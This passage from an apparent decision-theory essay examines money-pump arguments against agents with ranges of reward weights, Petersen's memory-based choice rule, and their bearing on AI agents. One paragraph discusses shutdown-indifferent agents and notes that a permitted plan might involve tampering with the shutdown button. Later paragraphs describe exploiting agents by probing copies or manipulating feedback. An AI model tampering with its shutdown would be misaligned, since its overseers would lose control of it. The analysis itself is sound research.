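Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, agree that the key question is whether an agent with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and argue that it can. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds Elga's case inadequate, and adds that exact probabilities have serious difficulty representing agnosticism. Their position is easier to defend when the agent chooses a plan for both offers. Of the four possible plans, only refusing both offers is dominated, so the agent can rule it out without settling on a weight. Taking only (3, −2) is best when w is at least 0.6, taking only (−2,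 3) is best when w is at most 0.4, and taking both is best in between.

### Paying to avoid a later choice

The worst-case value rule ranks all options by a single number, so an argument about unranked options doesn't apply to it. Seidenfeld's argument against the rule (2004) involves an agent that learns something between two choices. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) reworks his example. The version below translates it into rewards and uses a fair coin.

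The weight w lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Policy a is worth (1, 0), policy b is worth (0, 1), and a safe policy is worth 0.4 under both rewards. The agent picks one of two routes before the coin lands. The first reduces its reward by 0.40 and commits it to a on heads and b on tails. The second reduces its reward by 0.35 and lets it choose among a, b and the safe policy after seeing the result.

The first route is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 at every weight. The second route would be worth 0.15 if the agent followed policy a on heads and policy b on tails. But once the coin has landed, a and b each guarantee only 0.25, so the agent would take the safe policy, which would leave it with 0.05. The agent foresees this and takes the first route. It gives up an extra 0.05 to have fewer options, and under every reward it ends up with 0.10 when it could have had 0.15.

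If the agent can't randomise, maximality permits the safe policy after either result, so the agent may end up with 0.05 when 0.15 was available. E-admissibility rules out the safe policy because at every weight either a or b is worth at least 0.5.

The same reversal occurs with the six policies. Under the worst-case value rule, the agent prefers the mixture of policies 2 and 3, which has value 2.40 at every weight, to policy 5, whose worst-case value is 2.35. After the random draw, it holds either policy 2, which guarantees 1.20, or policy 3, which guarantees 2.28, and in both cases it would rather switch to policy 5. If it knows beforehand that it will have a chance to switch, it will give up as much as 0.05 in value to remove that chance, even though it could keep the mixture without any loss by not switching.

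Drawing again doesn't solve the problem. After any draw, a fresh draw still guarantees 2.40, so an agent that can always redraw prefers to do so and never acts. A randomised policy works only if the agent carries out whatever the draw selects.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that such reversals are very hard to avoid. Let H be a claim with a known probability, such as a coin landing heads, and let U be a claim for which the evidence is vague, such as r₁ being the correct reward. Suppose an agent would rather bet on H than on U, and also rather bet against H than against U. The agent then learns whether H and U have the same truth value.

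- If they do, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, and a bet against H pays the same as a bet against U. The agent no longer has either preference.
- If they don't, a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H, and a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U. Suppose the agent now likes betting on U at least as much as betting on H. Then its preference for betting on H has gone, whatever it learns. Suppose instead that it prefers betting on H. That amounts to preferring a bet against U to a bet against H, so its other preference has gone, whatever it learns.

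The agent therefore knows in advance that one of its preferences will disappear or reverse. It will pay a small amount not to learn the answer, because it expects to act on the new preference. The proof assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking before and after learning, that it ignores possibilities the evidence has ruled out, and that it takes its own future choices into account. Elga and Gustafsson give another version for agents that don't look ahead.

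Their result covers the worst-case value rule, but not maximality or E-admissibility, which leave some options unranked. It doesn't directly cover minimax regret either, because pairwise comparisons under that rule may not be transitive.

### Remembering what the agent has turned down

In all of these losses, the agent abandons its earlier reasoning. One remedy is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. The agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when a later step looks worse than the alternative. A resolute worst-case agent would take Seidenfeld's cheaper route, follow the coin and collect 0.15.

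Elga argues that if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors. This is a good objection for a person who can reconsider at any time, but it has less force for a machine that executes a fixed policy, because the machine doesn't reconsider. Sticking to a plan is still risky if the plan rests on a poor model of the future, since the agent needs some way to tell a good reason to reconsider from a bad one.

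*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a weaker commitment for agents that can't rank all their options. The agent may choose any plan that no plan still available beats, provided no other such plan beat it earlier. In practice, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Under this rule, an agent that has swapped A for B can't then accept C, because it gave up A, which is better than C under every reward. In Gustafsson's series, an agent that declined (0, 2) at offer 3 can't accept (−0.1, 1.9) at offer 4. It keeps A, so it isn't forced to accept offer 3 or offer 1. An agent that refused (3, −2) must accept (−2, 3), because refusing both is worse than accepting both.

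Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a plan that another available plan beats, even when chance events occur along the way. For agents that re-plan at each step, the result holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For agents that work backwards, it holds even if those probabilities do depend on later plans. A similar rule without the memory condition doesn't give agents that work backwards the same guarantee.

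The drawback is the one Elga described. An agent that has B and is offered C in exchange must refuse if it once had A, but may accept if it always had B. Anyone who thinks that only the remaining options matter will call this irrational. *On money pumps* suggests that the charge of irrationality depends heavily on that assumption. It proves that behaviour can be immune to money pumps, and can take every opportunity for gain, while violating all the standard consistency conditions. These two properties imply that the agent has a complete ranking only if two further conditions are added.

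### Does the agent end up acting on a single reward?

These remedies would have little point if they turned an agent with a reward set into one that maximises a single reward. They differ considerably in how close they come to doing this.

If an agent narrowed its reward set to fit each choice it made, swapping A for B would remove every weight above 0.5. Each further choice between unranked policies would remove more, and if each removed half of what was left, ten choices would reduce the range to about a thousandth of its original width. An arbitrary early choice would then constrain everything the agent did afterwards. The agent would also end up with a precise view of what the user wants, without any evidence from the user to support it.

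Petersen's rule leaves the agent more freedom. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B and is now offered D, worth (2.05, −0.1). The rule permits this swap because D is slightly better than A under r₁. But swapping A for B makes sense only if w is at most 0.5, and swapping B for D only if w is at least 0.506, so no single reward justifies both swaps.

D is the best of the three policies whenever w is at least 2/3, so an observer who saw only the final result could say that the agent had been maximising such a reward all along. More generally, when the agent can randomise and the reward set is convex, maximality and E-admissibility agree, so any agent that avoids dominated plans in a known process looks afterwards as if it had one reward. But the observer can't use that reward to predict the agent's other choices, because an agent with w = 0.8, for example, would never have accepted B.

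John Wentworth, who with David Lorell had argued that such agents choose dominated strategies, makes a related objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. He argues that the rule moves the whole problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. The article had already compared such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Anyone can predict where the mule will stop once it starts walking, but before that it was free to go to either one.

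Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on what the gap in the agent's preferences is meant to achieve. Petersen and Wentworth are discussing a proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown, because they have no preference about when it happens. Wentworth wants an agent that never spends resources on influencing the shutdown button. A rule that only permits several plans at the outset doesn't guarantee this, since one of those plans may involve tampering with the button. Petersen agrees that other parts of the proposal have to rule that out.

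Options that the agent hadn't foreseen can restrict it further, because each time it declines an option, it also rules out everything worse. Petersen proves that the agent can still choose freely among options that are unranked against each other and that no other option beats. Another result limits how many gaps in the agent's ranking can close, but it assumes that being rankable is transitive, which is false for most reward sets. For example, (3, 3) beats both A and B, so each can be ranked against it, but A and B can't be ranked against each other.

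### Agents in use

An agent that starts each session without a record of the options it has declined can't follow Petersen's rule. A user could get it to swap A for B on Monday and B for C on Tuesday. The developer could store the declined options, or at least those that no other declined option beats. Without any record, the agent could settle every open choice with the same reward from the set, which protects it but amounts to having one reward. It could also keep to its status quo, which prevents losses but forgoes gains like the one from the two offers.

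The same problem arises when copies of an agent choose at the same time. Suppose one copy is offered (3, −2) and another is offered (−2, 3). If each judges its own offer by the worst case, both refuse, and their owner misses a sure gain of 1. Copies that act on different rewards can do worse. Suppose one acts on w = 0.3 and accepts a change of (−1, 0.9), while the other acts on w = 0.7 and accepts a change of (0.9, −1). Each copy is consistent, but together they lose 0.1 under both rewards. Giving all the copies the same reward would prevent this, as would a central check on their combined trades.

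Gustafsson notes that a money pump that permits a loss without forcing it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the agent may stop at B and leave the exploiter with a trade that wasn't worth making. But if the agent is a program that breaks ties in a fixed way, a user can try offers on one copy, learn how it responds, and then use only the sequences that work. Breaking ties at random makes this harder, though the program still loses when its random choices happen to complete a losing sequence.

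An AI agent that loses money in a series of trades may have incomplete preferences, but it may also have misread an offer, chosen with some random error, or changed its goal halfway. A fairer test would first offer A, B and C together. If the agent picks C, it has made a mistake that only interval dominance, among the rules, permits. If it reliably avoids C there but reaches it through two separate swaps, it is behaving as maximality and E-admissibility allow for an agent without memory. If the loss disappears once the agent can see a list of what it has declined, the loss was due to its lack of memory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that rationality doesn't require global coherence, that AI systems can work without it, and that we can learn little from expected utility theory about how such systems will behave.

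The most direct way to exploit an agent with a reward set may be to change the set. Suppose a user's feedback first convinces the agent that w is at most 0.3, and it replaces its old set with this range. B is now better than A under every remaining reward, so every rule requires the agent to swap A for B. Interval dominance is looser and doesn't always require a swap in such cases, but it does here. New feedback then convinces the agent that w is at least 0.7, and every rule requires it to swap B for C. An agent with a single reward would be exploited in the same way if each round of feedback replaced that reward. If the agent instead keeps only the rewards that fit all the feedback so far, none remain after the second message, so it can tell that something is wrong before it gives up B.
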